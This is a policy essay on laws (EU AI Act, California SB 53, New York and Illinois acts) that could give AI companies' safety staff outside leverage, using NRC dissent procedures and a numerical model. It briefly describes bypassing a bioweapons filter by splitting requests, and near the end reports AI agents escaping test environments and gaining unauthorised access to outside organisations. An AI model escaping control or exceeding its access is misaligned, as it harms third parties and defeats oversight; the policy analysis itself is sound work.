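# Legal duties that would give AI companies' internal safety staff outside leverage

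## Why internal safety staff lack leverage and how a legal duty could supply it

Companies that build the most capable AI models employ people to work out how those models could cause serious harm. The European Union has required large developers to do this work since August 2025, and California has since January 2026. New York will follow in January 2027, and Illinois in stages up to January 2028. These are assessment duties, meaning legal obligations to evaluate a model's risks and document or report the result. They ensure that somebody looks for dangers, but do much less to determine what happens when staff find one and managers want to release the model anyway.

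Internal safety staff, the employees who test for, assess or reduce the risks of their own employer's models, can advise and argue but normally cannot stop a release. Any further influence has to come from outside leverage, meaning the prospect that a regulator, a court, an independent examiner or the public could learn what the staff found and act on it. A law could create this leverage by requiring companies to record their reasons for overruling a safety finding, by opening those records to regulators, by putting the findings before the public or a court, or by protecting employees who take them to an authority or an outside examiner. Under any of these designs, everyone in the company has a reason not to write a document that could hurt it. A good design makes it riskier for the company to overrule a sound finding while leaving staff willing to put findings in writing.

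### The weeks before a release

Safety staff begin by drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities. They may work with a version that lacks the usual refusals, and check whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen or break into a computer network unaided. Then they test whether users could get past the safeguards meant to block those abilities, such as filters that scan requests and answers. They compare the results with thresholds the company set in advance, write up a conclusion and recommend what to do. METR, an independent evaluation organisation that summarises AI safety laws, notes that the EU's Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release.

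The recommendation then goes to people who can reject it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. There are respectable reasons for such arrangements. Tests can mislead, executives have to weigh matters that an evaluator never sees, and a safety team with an unconditional veto might use it too freely.

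Still, under this arrangement the staff can do little more than persuade. If management disagrees, staff can escalate inside the company or resign, and confidentiality agreements limit what they may tell anyone outside. They also depend on the company for their jobs, which drew public attention in October 2026 when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over what it called a breach of trust.

In a hypothetical case, a large San Francisco developer with customers in Europe plans to release a new model. Two weeks before the release, its safety team finds that a filter meant to block help with biological weapons lets most requests through once a tester splits them into harmless-looking pieces. The team writes a memo recommending a two-month delay while engineers rebuild the filter. Executives discuss the memo, conclude that account monitoring will catch serious misuse, and release the model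 on schedule. Nobody outside the company learns of the disagreement.

### The laws that require an assessment

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers whose models may pose systemic risk. By default, these are models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, but the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules, can exempt a model above that line or include one below it. Providers must assess and reduce risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They can show compliance through the voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Signatories agree to send the AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the European market. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained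 the power to enforce them a year later, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most duties fall on large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help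 with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. By the day they release a new frontier model, these developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

New York's RAISE Act covers the same developers and risks. It requires a more detailed framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the attorney general announced on 17 November a unit to enforce the Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by that date.

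Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The act also follows California on scope, and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says the whistleblower rules and a disclosure statement to the state start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audits on 1 January 2028. The auditor checks whether the company followed the required processes. METR points out that the audit doesn't cover whether the models are safe.

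The firm regards the three state laws together as a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in all three states. The Governor of California's press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

All three state laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations, which is now a less reliable way to identify the riskiest models than it once was. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote as Anthropic's chief science officer that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes this to better algorithms, which now deliver capability that once took far more computing, according to Radar Digital's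 *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's figure is comparable with SB 53's threshold. The law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and so does Anthropic, according to a company clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Anthropic does not escape SB 53 this way. A company becomes a frontier developer once it "has trained, or initiated the training of" a single model above the threshold, and a statement about "most" models implies that others are above it. But the framework and the published assessments concern only "frontier models", each of which must itself exceed 10^26 operations. A covered developer could therefore release a very capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations without having to publish a summary of its risk assessment. SB 53's whistleblower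 provisions cover more models because they define catastrophic risk by reference to "foundation models", a category with no computing threshold. An employee of the same company who reports a danger in the smaller model is therefore still protected. In Europe, a model of that size is well above the threshold for the presumption.

California's legislators deliberately excluded models below the threshold. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists that exclusion among the amendments that narrowed the bill. Other amendments removed an independent audit that would have started in 2030 and the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the bill covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them.

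### What an assessment duty leaves to management

Suppose the model in the invented case exceeds 10^26 operations, so that SB 53 applies in full. When the developer releases the model, it must write and publish a summary of its assessments and their results. It may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and a responsible company would withhold a working method for getting past a bioweapons filter. The developer could reduce the summary to one sentence saying that testing found a weakness in one safeguard and that the company judged the remaining risk acceptable. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the developer could not write that the filter works, but the one-sentence summary would probably comply.

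SB 53 doesn't prohibit release after a bad result unless the developer's own framework does. The Act requires that framework to describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model. Executives who read the memo and decided against it have carried out such a review. The filter's failure in the laboratory doesn't trigger an incident report either, because the Act defines a critical safety incident as actual harm or injury, or a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If the developer breaks the rules, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

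*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the thinking behind the Act. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. This is a sensible way to learn about a technology that changes every few months, but it works less well when people inside a company disagree. A public body can check only the claims it receives, and the company submits the position management settled on, without a separate account of the safety team's view.

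European law comes closer. Before putting the model on the market, a signatory of the Code has to explain to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable. It also commits to letting staff challenge risk decisions openly and to keeping its risk managers independent. Officials can ask questions about the explanation, but the company writes it, and an official who has never heard of the memo would have to guess that there was something to ask about.

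Assessment duties are still useful because they give safety teams a budget and a place in the release schedule, and because a company that has assessed a risk cannot later claim that it never looked for it. That may be enough where managers are open to persuasion.

### How environmental analysts gained influence

The same problem arose in American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the environmental effects of any major project, and of the alternatives, before going ahead. Many of these agencies existed to build dams or sell timber, so there was good reason to expect that they would write the statements and then proceed as planned.

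The political scientist Serge Taylor examined what happened instead in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. To write the statements, the agencies hired biologists and other environmental specialists, who joined organisations run by engineers and foresters with different priorities. On their own, these analysts would have had little influence. On Taylor's account, they gained it because people outside the agency scrutinised their work. Agencies had to circulate draft statements to other agencies and the public, and had to answer the comments. Environmental groups could challenge a poor statement in court, and a judge could halt the project until the agency repaired it. An analyst could now tell a project manager that leaving out the damage to a river would delay the project by a year. The outside groups in turn depended on the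 detailed knowledge that the analysts had gathered.

This did not require judges to agree with the analysts. The Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the statute prohibits uninformed decisions rather than unwise ones, so an agency may build a dam once it has honestly described the harm. The analysts' leverage came from delay, embarrassment, and the risk that somebody outside would notice a gap in the analysis.

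Taylor's evidence is a close study of two agencies, mostly in the 1970s, and it cannot show how many projects changed because of the analysts. The parallel with AI is also imperfect. Dams take years to plan, while model releases take weeks, and companies can claim trade secrets over their reasoning in a way that public agencies cannot. Most important, the AI laws omit many of the procedures that Taylor thought mattered. SB 53 requires publication by the day of release, but it doesn't require a draft or responses to comments, and private groups cannot sue to enforce it. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final law, explicitly rules out private lawsuits.

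The later history of environmental statements also shows how such a duty can become burdensome and lose some of its leverage. In 2020 the White House Council on Environmental Quality found that final statements averaged 661 pages and the whole process averaged four and a half years. A common explanation, though not the only one, is that agencies fear lawsuits and write the statements to withstand a judge's review. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a statement has to cover. Agencies must still write the statements, but an analyst's warning about losing in court now carries less weight.

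### A model of the decision to overrule

A small calculation helps to show how these pieces interact. The model is illustrative and its numbers are invented. Let B be what the company gains by releasing the model now instead of following the safety team's advice. Let r be the chance that the team's finding gets into writing, q the chance that a written finding reaches an outsider who can act on it, and L the loss the company suffers if that happens. Management, if it thinks only about money, overrules the finding when

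B > r × q × L

Take B as $100 million and L as $500 million. The table works through three situations.

| Situation | r | q | Expected cost of overruling | What management does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders rarely see internal findings | 0.8 | 0.05 | $20 million | Overrules |
| Outsiders often see them, and staff write as before | 0.8 | 0.5 | $200 million | Follows the advice |
| Outsiders often see them, and staff mostly stop writing | 0.05 | 0.5 | $12.5 million | Overrules |

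Before the law, overruling the safety team has an expected cost of $20 million and brings in $100 million, so the company releases the model. A law that raises q from 0.05 to 0.5 increases the expected cost to $200 million, which reverses the decision if nothing else changes. But if staff respond to the law by writing down one finding in twenty instead of four in five, the expected cost falls to $12.5 million, and the safety team has less leverage than it had before the law.

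When the chance of exposure, q, is 0.5, the law changes the decision only if the chance of a written finding, r, is above 100 ÷ (0.5 × 500), or 0.4. If r is between 0.08 and 0.4, the law raises the expected loss from overruling staff, but not enough to change the decision. Below 0.08, the law does harm because the expected loss is smaller than it was before. Wider access helps only if it raises the chance of exposure by a larger factor than it lowers the chance of a written finding. In this example it does harm, because exposure became ten times as likely while written findings became sixteen times less likely.

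By the same arithmetic, two simple remedies are too weak. The first is to make staff write everything down and change nothing else. With q at 0.05, even a perfect record (r = 1) produces an expected cost of only $25 million. The second is to rely on the fines already in SB 53. Even if discovery is certain, a single violation costs at most $1 million, a hundredth of what the release is worth in this example. A loss of $500 million would have to come from lawsuits, departing customers, falling investor confidence or a penalty on the European scale. The AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $17 billion, the maximum is about $510 million.

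The model's biggest omission is that safety findings can be wrong. Under the formula, management has just as much reason to heed a mistaken finding as a sound one. Suppose a team raises ten alarms of this kind, six of them sound, and the law makes management heed all ten. Six dangerous releases are delayed for repairs, and four harmless ones are delayed needlessly, at a cost of $400 million. Whether heeding all ten is worthwhile depends on how much damage the six dangerous releases would have done. The formula leaves this out because L measures the company's loss, not the public's. The trade-off improves if outsiders can tell a reasonable decision to overrule from a reckless one, because the company then has little to fear from overruling a finding on good grounds.

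The model has other gaps. A catastrophe would hurt the developer whether or not anyone had written a memo, and that prospect already restrains management to some degree. An employee can tell an authority about a finding that was never written down. Executives care about their own reputations and legal exposure as well as the company's finances, and some of them want to do the right thing. Written findings also vary in how clearly they state a problem. A memo that says the filter "may benefit from further hardening" counts as a written finding in the model but would alarm nobody. The numbers matter less than the structure, in which a low value for any one factor in the product r × q × L offsets high values for the others.

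### Five tests for a legal design

Each part of the calculation suggests a question to ask about any proposal for giving safety staff outside leverage, and so do some of the factors the calculation leaves out.

1. Does a record exist? This is r in the model. A log of test results is only a start, because it does not show that anyone recommended delay, who decided against it, or why.

2. Who outside the company sees the record? This makes up most of q. A right to ask for documents is worth less than it seems if the official has no way of knowing which documents to ask for.

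3. Do they see it before release? The model ignores timing and treats leverage purely as a deterrent. An outsider who learns of the failed filter in time can also help to prevent the harm, but in the invented case there are only fourteen days. California's usual deadline for incident reports is fifteen days after discovery, and developers send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments every three months. Neither would arrive in time, even if it applied to a failed filter.

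4. What can they do about it? This sets L, and it also decides whether a reader counts as someone "who can act" at all. The possible answers run from an awkward letter, through a fine or a lawsuit, to an order that takes the model off the market.

5. What does the design cost in candour and false alarms? Candour suffers through record avoidance, which means keeping damaging findings out of writing, softening them, or routing them through lawyers so that outsiders cannot obtain them. The false alarms are the mistaken findings that hold up a harmless model because management no longer dares to overrule them.

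The memo in the invented case does poorly on the first test. It exists because the safety team chose to write it. Management answered in a meeting, and SB 53 does not require anyone to record who made the decision or why.

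## Duties to record a safety objection and the reason for overruling it

If the executives in the invented case had to answer the safety team's memo in writing, the company would have a dissent record, which is a dated document stating a safety objection, who overruled it and why. Most other ways of giving safety staff outside leverage depend on such a record, because regulators, courts and auditors can read an objection only if someone wrote it down. The main laws on frontier AI don't require a dissent record, but European data protection guidance, a bill in the US Congress and the US nuclear regulator's rules for its own staff come closer to doing so.

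### What a dissent record has to contain

The table fills in a record for the invented case, with invented details.

| Entry | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and evidence | The filter let through 70 of 100 requests that testers had split into pieces; test log attached | Outsiders cannot judge whether the objection was sound |
| Author | Head of biological safeguards testing | An investigator has nobody to question |
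| Recommendation | Delay the release by two months and rebuild the filter | Managers can say that they never rejected anything |
| Decision-maker | Chief executive | Nobody in particular is responsible |
| Reasons | Account monitoring will catch serious misuse | A careful decision looks the same as a reckless one |
| Dates | Objection on 1 June, decision on 8 June, release on 15 June | The company can compose its reasons after an accident |

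The reasons are the hardest entry to get right, because a company could write "leadership judged the remaining risk acceptable" without explaining why. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's directive on staff dissent sets a better standard by requiring that an independent reader be able to understand the basis for the decision (NRC, 2023).

Written reasons can also help the company. If they showed that it had tested its account monitoring and caught 95 of 100 simulated attackers before they got any useful help, a regulator would probably accept the decision to release. The record would also show if the executives had merely expected the monitoring to work without testing it.

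Identifying the author is riskier because it exposes the employee to retaliation. In its directive, the NRC tells staff to use job titles instead of names when they describe their objection, and it lets a manager file for an employee who wants confidentiality. But in a six-person safety team, a job title may be enough to identify the author.

### The rule on data protection officers

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must write an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a high-risk way. If it has a data protection officer, it must ask for the officer's advice, but it may reject that advice. The officer's position resembles a safety team's, with more legal protection. The officer reports to top management, and the organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job.

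Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, an organisation that disagrees with its data protection officer's advice should "specifically justify in writing why the advice has not been taken into account" in its data protection impact assessment. This is very nearly the rule needed for recording dissent, but it is only guidance. The regulation requires the organisation to seek the officer's advice but does not require it to explain why it rejected that advice.

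A newer document calls for less explanation. In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, adopted a standard form for public consultation. EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) has one field for the officer's advice and another for how the organisation implemented it. It also has a log of changes and a space for dated approval by a responsible official, such as the chief executive. But no field calls for the reasons for rejecting advice, and explaining the final decision is optional. The Board describes the form as the minimum that organisations should always document, so a company could complete every compulsory field without explaining why it rejected its officer's advice.

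### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), would require companies to assess the effects of automated systems that help to decide important matters in people's lives, such as loans, jobs and housing. Companies would also have to consult people inside and outside the organisation, and the bill names employees, "ethics teams" and "responsible technology teams" among the insiders. For each consultation, the company would have to record the date, a point of contact, the recommendations it adopted, and "any recommendations not used and the rationale for such nonuse".

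The bill also requires companies to document any likely serious harm that they left unaddressed, and to explain why. This would cover cases where staff identified a danger but recommended nothing. Companies would have to keep the documents for three years after they stop using the system.

The bill would require all this only "to the extent possible", and the consultation record wouldn't have to name the person who turned a recommendation down. The bill also wouldn't cover a filter against bioweapons requests, because such a filter isn't used to decide anything about a consumer's loan or job. Senator Ron Wyden introduced earlier versions in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and none passed. The current version is still in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025). It will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in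 January 2027.

### How the nuclear regulator handles dissent

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the most developed procedure, but it applies only to the agency's own staff and contractors, not to the companies it regulates. An employee who disagrees with a draft can refuse to sign it and file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has settled its position, the employee can file a "differing professional opinion", following the steps in the 2023 directive.

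1. The employee files a form that describes the agency's position, the objection, its importance for safety, the likely consequences if the agency doesn't change course, and alternatives.
2. A programme manager screens the filing and may try to settle the matter informally.
3. A panel, normally of three people, investigates. One member comes from a list that the employee may supply, and none should have authority over the employee. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee before it starts.
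4. The panel sends a report to a senior manager, who does not have to follow it. The manager answers the employee in a memo that gives a decision and the reasons.
5. The employee can appeal to the agency's top official or, for some offices, to the commissioners. The agency keeps the whole file for 30 years.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, points out in *NRC’s Decision Making* that the employee's single nominee can never form a majority on the panel. But the manager has to reply to an independent report as well as to the objector, which makes the objection harder to dismiss as one person's eccentricity.

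Until recently the procedure was far too slow for AI companies to copy. The 2023 directive allowed 135 business days for a differing opinion, while the safety team in the invented case has ten before the release. In March 2026 the agency cut the target to 11 to 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences are a closer match for a model release because they come before the decision. They used to take 59 business days and now have a target of 11 to 15. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 business days, which would fit into a release schedule, though two cases are limited evidence. Part of the time saved comes from ranking objections by their importance for safety and spending less effort on minor ones. An AI company that copied this would need somebody other than the release manager to do the ranking.

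Staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. The low number might mean that colleagues usually settle their differences, or that they are afraid to file. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, warned that the number can rise or fall for good or bad reasons and so does not measure success. The directive holds the number down by telling employees to try informal discussion first, and it requires no written record of those discussions.

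Surveys suggest that fear explains part of the low figure. In 2015 about 62 per cent of employees said they would be willing to use the procedures and about 15 per cent said they would not. According to an internal study in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), 82 per cent of the unwilling employees cited negative consequences. The same study describes a 2010 audit in which the inspector general found several employees whose performance ratings fell immediately after they filed a non-concurrence, though the auditors could not establish that filing caused the drop.

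People who had filed dissents gave a more negative account. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey in which three quarters of them reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 per cent felt excluded from work, and only 32 per cent thought the agency had fully considered their views. These results are the perceptions of a very small group. The NRC later redacted its figures on filers from the 2018 release because the group was so small that readers could identify individuals.

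The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) was larger, with responses from 2,132 of 2,802 employees. Staff without supervisory duties rated the dissent procedures significantly less favourably than employees overall did, while senior and middle managers rated them much more favourably. An AI company's executives could likewise sincerely believe that their procedure works while the staff who need it avoid it.

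Harrison also looked at how other organisations handle dissent. At the Food and Drug Administration's drug centre, a decision-maker who departs from a recommendation has to write a memo explaining why. Survey results there improved after the agency made differing opinions much more visible. The review gives no figures, but this is some evidence that wider visibility doesn't always make staff more fearful.

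### What AI laws require companies to write down

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including a detailed description of how they evaluated the model, the results, and any adversarial testing. That documentation would probably include the failed filter test, but it would not have to include the recommendation to delay or the executives' answer.

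The Code of Practice goes somewhat further, because the safety report for the AI Office must describe how the company decided to proceed. An honest account might well mention that the safety team objected, but the Code doesn't require the report to include internal objections. The Code also commits companies to open challenge and suggests anonymous surveys of whether staff feel able to speak up, but a company can meet that commitment through frank meetings that it doesn't record.

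SB 53 does not require the published framework or the assessment summaries to mention disagreement. Its closest equivalent to a dissent record is the requirement that large frontier developers give covered employees (those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents) a way to anonymously report a serious danger or a breach of the Act. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and response, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. This creates a written record only if an employee reports the disagreement as a serious danger or a breach, and the company need not give reasons for continuing as planned.

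METR notes that from 2028, Illinois's auditors will have to explain any material departure from the Act's framework requirements and the reasons for it. If the company's framework promised to delay a release after a failed filter test, the audit should include the company's reasons for going ahead. Going ahead would not be a departure if the framework left the decision to management.

| Source of the duty | Objection recorded? | Decision-maker recorded? | Reasons for rejection recorded? | Status for AI developers |
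|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 EU guidelines on data protection officers | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Guidance, for personal data only |
| EDPB template | Yes | Yes | Optional | Consultation version, for personal data only |
| US bill on automated decisions | Yes | No | Yes | Not law |
| NRC directive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
| AI Act and Code of Practice | No | Partly | No | In force; the Code is voluntary |
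| SB 53 | Only as an internal report | No | No | In force |

### Company procedures for rejecting advice

Some companies have voluntarily adopted part of a dissent record. OpenAI's April 2025 framework commits the company to documenting the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. However, the framework does not commit the company to documenting why leadership rejected a recommendation.

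Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, a corporate governance body judges whether a safety case is adequate. Like Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the framework makes fairly clear who decides but does not set out a standard written reply to an objection.

In California, a company could legally bind itself to give written reasons for overruling a safety objection by promising to do so in its framework, because developers must follow the frameworks they publish. This rule also discourages companies from making the promise, because they risk a fine for failing to supply written reasons only if they have promised them.

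### How findings stay out of the record

If California required a dissent record whenever management rejected a written safety recommendation, the company in the invented case could avoid creating the record at four points.

Managers could avoid a duty to record why they overruled a safety objection by limiting what gets tested. If they approve tests of a filter that use only single requests, and leave out requests that a tester splits into pieces, the filter passes. The test report is then accurate but contains no finding for managers to overrule.

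If the team has already found the weakness, its leader can describe it to an executive on a call. The executive says the schedule will stand, and the leader then sees little point in writing a memo.

Even when staff write a memo, it can become milder as it goes through drafts. For example, "Delay the release by two months" may become "consider further work on the filter after release". If management accepts that milder recommendation, there is no rejection to record.

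Finally, the team can send its draft to a lawyer and ask for legal advice. In the United States, privilege may then protect the communication from disclosure, though not the underlying facts. Copying in a lawyer does not by itself make a message privileged, but an outsider may need months to successfully challenge a claim of privilege. In the meantime, the lawyer may suggest changes to the draft, a practice at issue in court disputes over Meta's research on teenagers.

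Google's conduct shows that a large technology company can make it routine to avoid leaving written evidence. In the US government's antitrust case over its search engine, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in August 2024 that he was taken aback by how far the company went "to avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants". Google trained employees to avoid terms such as "market share", encouraged them to copy lawyers into messages, and for years let internal chats disappear after 24 hours by default. The case concerned competition rather than safety, but a company that overrules a safety objection has the same incentive to keep it out of the record.

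Two studies suggest why staff might agree to leave a safety finding out of writing. Rakova and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations, who commonly complained of a lack of accountability, misaligned incentives, and decision-making that reacted only to outside pressure. Widder and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21. Money worries, immigration status and a junior position all limited what people felt able to do about an ethical concern. Neither study measured how often staff leave findings out of writing, so the size of the effect at AI companies is unknown.

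### Counter-measures

The law could require a record whenever a test result crosses a threshold that the company set in advance, so that the duty does not depend on an employee deciding to object. It could also require the head of each testing team to sign a statement before release, either listing unresolved objections or confirming that there are none. An oral briefing would then not be enough, because the head would have to put any unresolved objection in writing or sign a false statement.

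In the earlier numerical example, a trigger would have to catch only a little over a third of the findings that staff would otherwise leave unwritten for the law to change management's decision. Wider access led staff to write down only one finding in twenty, and the law changed the decision only if the chance of a written finding was above 0.4. A trigger that catches a share t of the unwritten findings raises that chance from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.95t, which exceeds 0.4 once t is above about 0.37.

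The NRC's non-concurrence procedure already works partly like this, since a reviewer has to either sign a draft or refuse. Social pressure can still lead reviewers to sign drafts they disagree with. A participant in an NRC focus group, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC and Safety Culture*, described the unwritten policy as "you will not — not concur". Triggers also don't help when testing is too narrow, because a test that nobody runs can't produce a result that crosses a threshold. To address this, the company would have to write its test plan before it sees any results and record every later cut, with the name of whoever ordered it.

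Giving safety staff control over the text of their objections is meant to prevent others from softening them. The safety team's words would enter the record unchanged and management would reply in a separate document, much as US law bars officials from altering a drug reviewer's conclusions. Lawyers could still advise the company, but in their own memo. This control would do little to stop staff from toning down their own memos for fear of a poor performance review, so it depends on protection from retaliation.

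A ban on changing the record later costs little and is fairly easy to enforce, because software can keep every version and its date, and the company can add corrections without deleting the original. The ban prevents executives from improving their reasons after an accident. Federal law already makes it a crime to falsify or destroy a document to obstruct a federal investigation, but a routine edit made before anyone has thought of an investigation is much harder to prosecute. A ban on changes does not help if a finding was never recorded.

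Developers need to keep records long enough for harm to appear and for somebody to investigate it. SB 53 requires them to keep for five years the information they redact from published documents. Illinois requires them to keep the full audit report for as long as they deploy the model, plus five years. For a model in service for two years, the Illinois period is seven years, the congressional bill's would be five, and the NRC's is 30 regardless of time in service. Periods tied to deployment work poorly when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because other people can keep running copies long after the developer stops offering the model.

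## Regulator access to internal records of dissent

A company can keep a dissent record for thirty years without anyone outside the company reading it. Regulators are the obvious first outside readers, because they can study how a bioweapons filter failed without publishing the method, and some can order a company to act. They can obtain internal records in four ways.

| Route | What starts it | Can it come before release? | Must officials suspect something first? |
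|---|---|---|---|
| Routine filing | A date or event named in the law | Yes, if the deadline falls before release | No |
| Demand on request | A written request from the regulator | Only if the law covers unreleased models | No, but they have to know what to ask |
| Inspection | A decision to examine the company or its model | Only if the law covers unreleased models | Depends on the law |
| Subpoena | An investigation into a possible breach of law | Rarely in practice | Usually |

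In the invented case, a regulator would have had one week to affect the release, from the chief executive's decision on 8 June to the release on 15 June.

### What the European Commission can ask for

The EU relies mainly on requests for information. The AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that providers must keep and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether they comply. The power to demand additional information matters more here, because the required documentation need not include staff objections.

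A request has to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and "specify what information is required". Because the Article requires an official to specify information, not documents, she doesn't need to know that the memo exists. She could ask the company to list every written recommendation to delay or restrict the model that management did not follow, and to give management's reasons. That request is specific enough to answer, and the company would have to disclose the memo.

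Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand only information that is necessary for checking compliance. Nothing in the Act forbids managers to overrule their staff, so a company could refuse to hand over records of dissent on the ground that they aren't necessary. The Commission's best reply is that the Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a warning that a safeguard failed is evidence of whether they did. The Commission would need to explain that link in its request. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice annulled a demand for information because the Commission had explained its purpose too vaguely.

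Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a provider that ignores a request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, faces the same maximum fine as for breaking the Act's main rules, even if it was only negligent. The executives in the invented case may break no rule by keeping quiet about the memo, but if the AI Office asks whether safety staff advised against release, answering no would expose the company to that fine.

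Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to keep the information it receives confidential, including trade secrets and source code, with an exception for cases such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

The European Commission's *Article 92* page says the AI Office can evaluate a model itself to check compliance when a request has not produced enough information, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

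An evaluation could uncover the failed filter even if nobody had written a memo, because the experts could split harmful requests into pieces and see what got through. Evaluation is therefore a partial remedy for record avoidance, but without the memo the experts would have to think of that test themselves. The articles also do not let officials enter a company's offices and search its files, which the Commission can do in competition cases. Before demanding access to a model, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" about internal testing and procedures, which would be a good time to ask about overruled findings.

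Article 93 of the EU AI Act provides the strongest sanction. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that a company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. The company in the invented case could promise to keep the model off the European market until its engineers rebuilt the filter.

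### Whether these powers reach an unreleased model

The law does not clearly let the Commission evaluate models before release, although *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it can. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A "provider" is also defined as somebody who places a model on the market. On this reading, a developer could refuse to answer questions about a model still in development.

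The company in the invented case already sells older models in Europe, so the AI Office could ask how it assesses their risks and handles objections to them. If the company had signed the Code of Practice, it would also have to give the Office a safety report before the new model went on sale. But it would have a respectable legal argument for withholding the memo until 15 June.

In the summer of 2026, during testing, an OpenAI agent escaped its environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape at that stage. Google disclosed a similar incident in September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported legal experts' doubts about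 how far the Commission's powers extend.

### The AI Office's first requests

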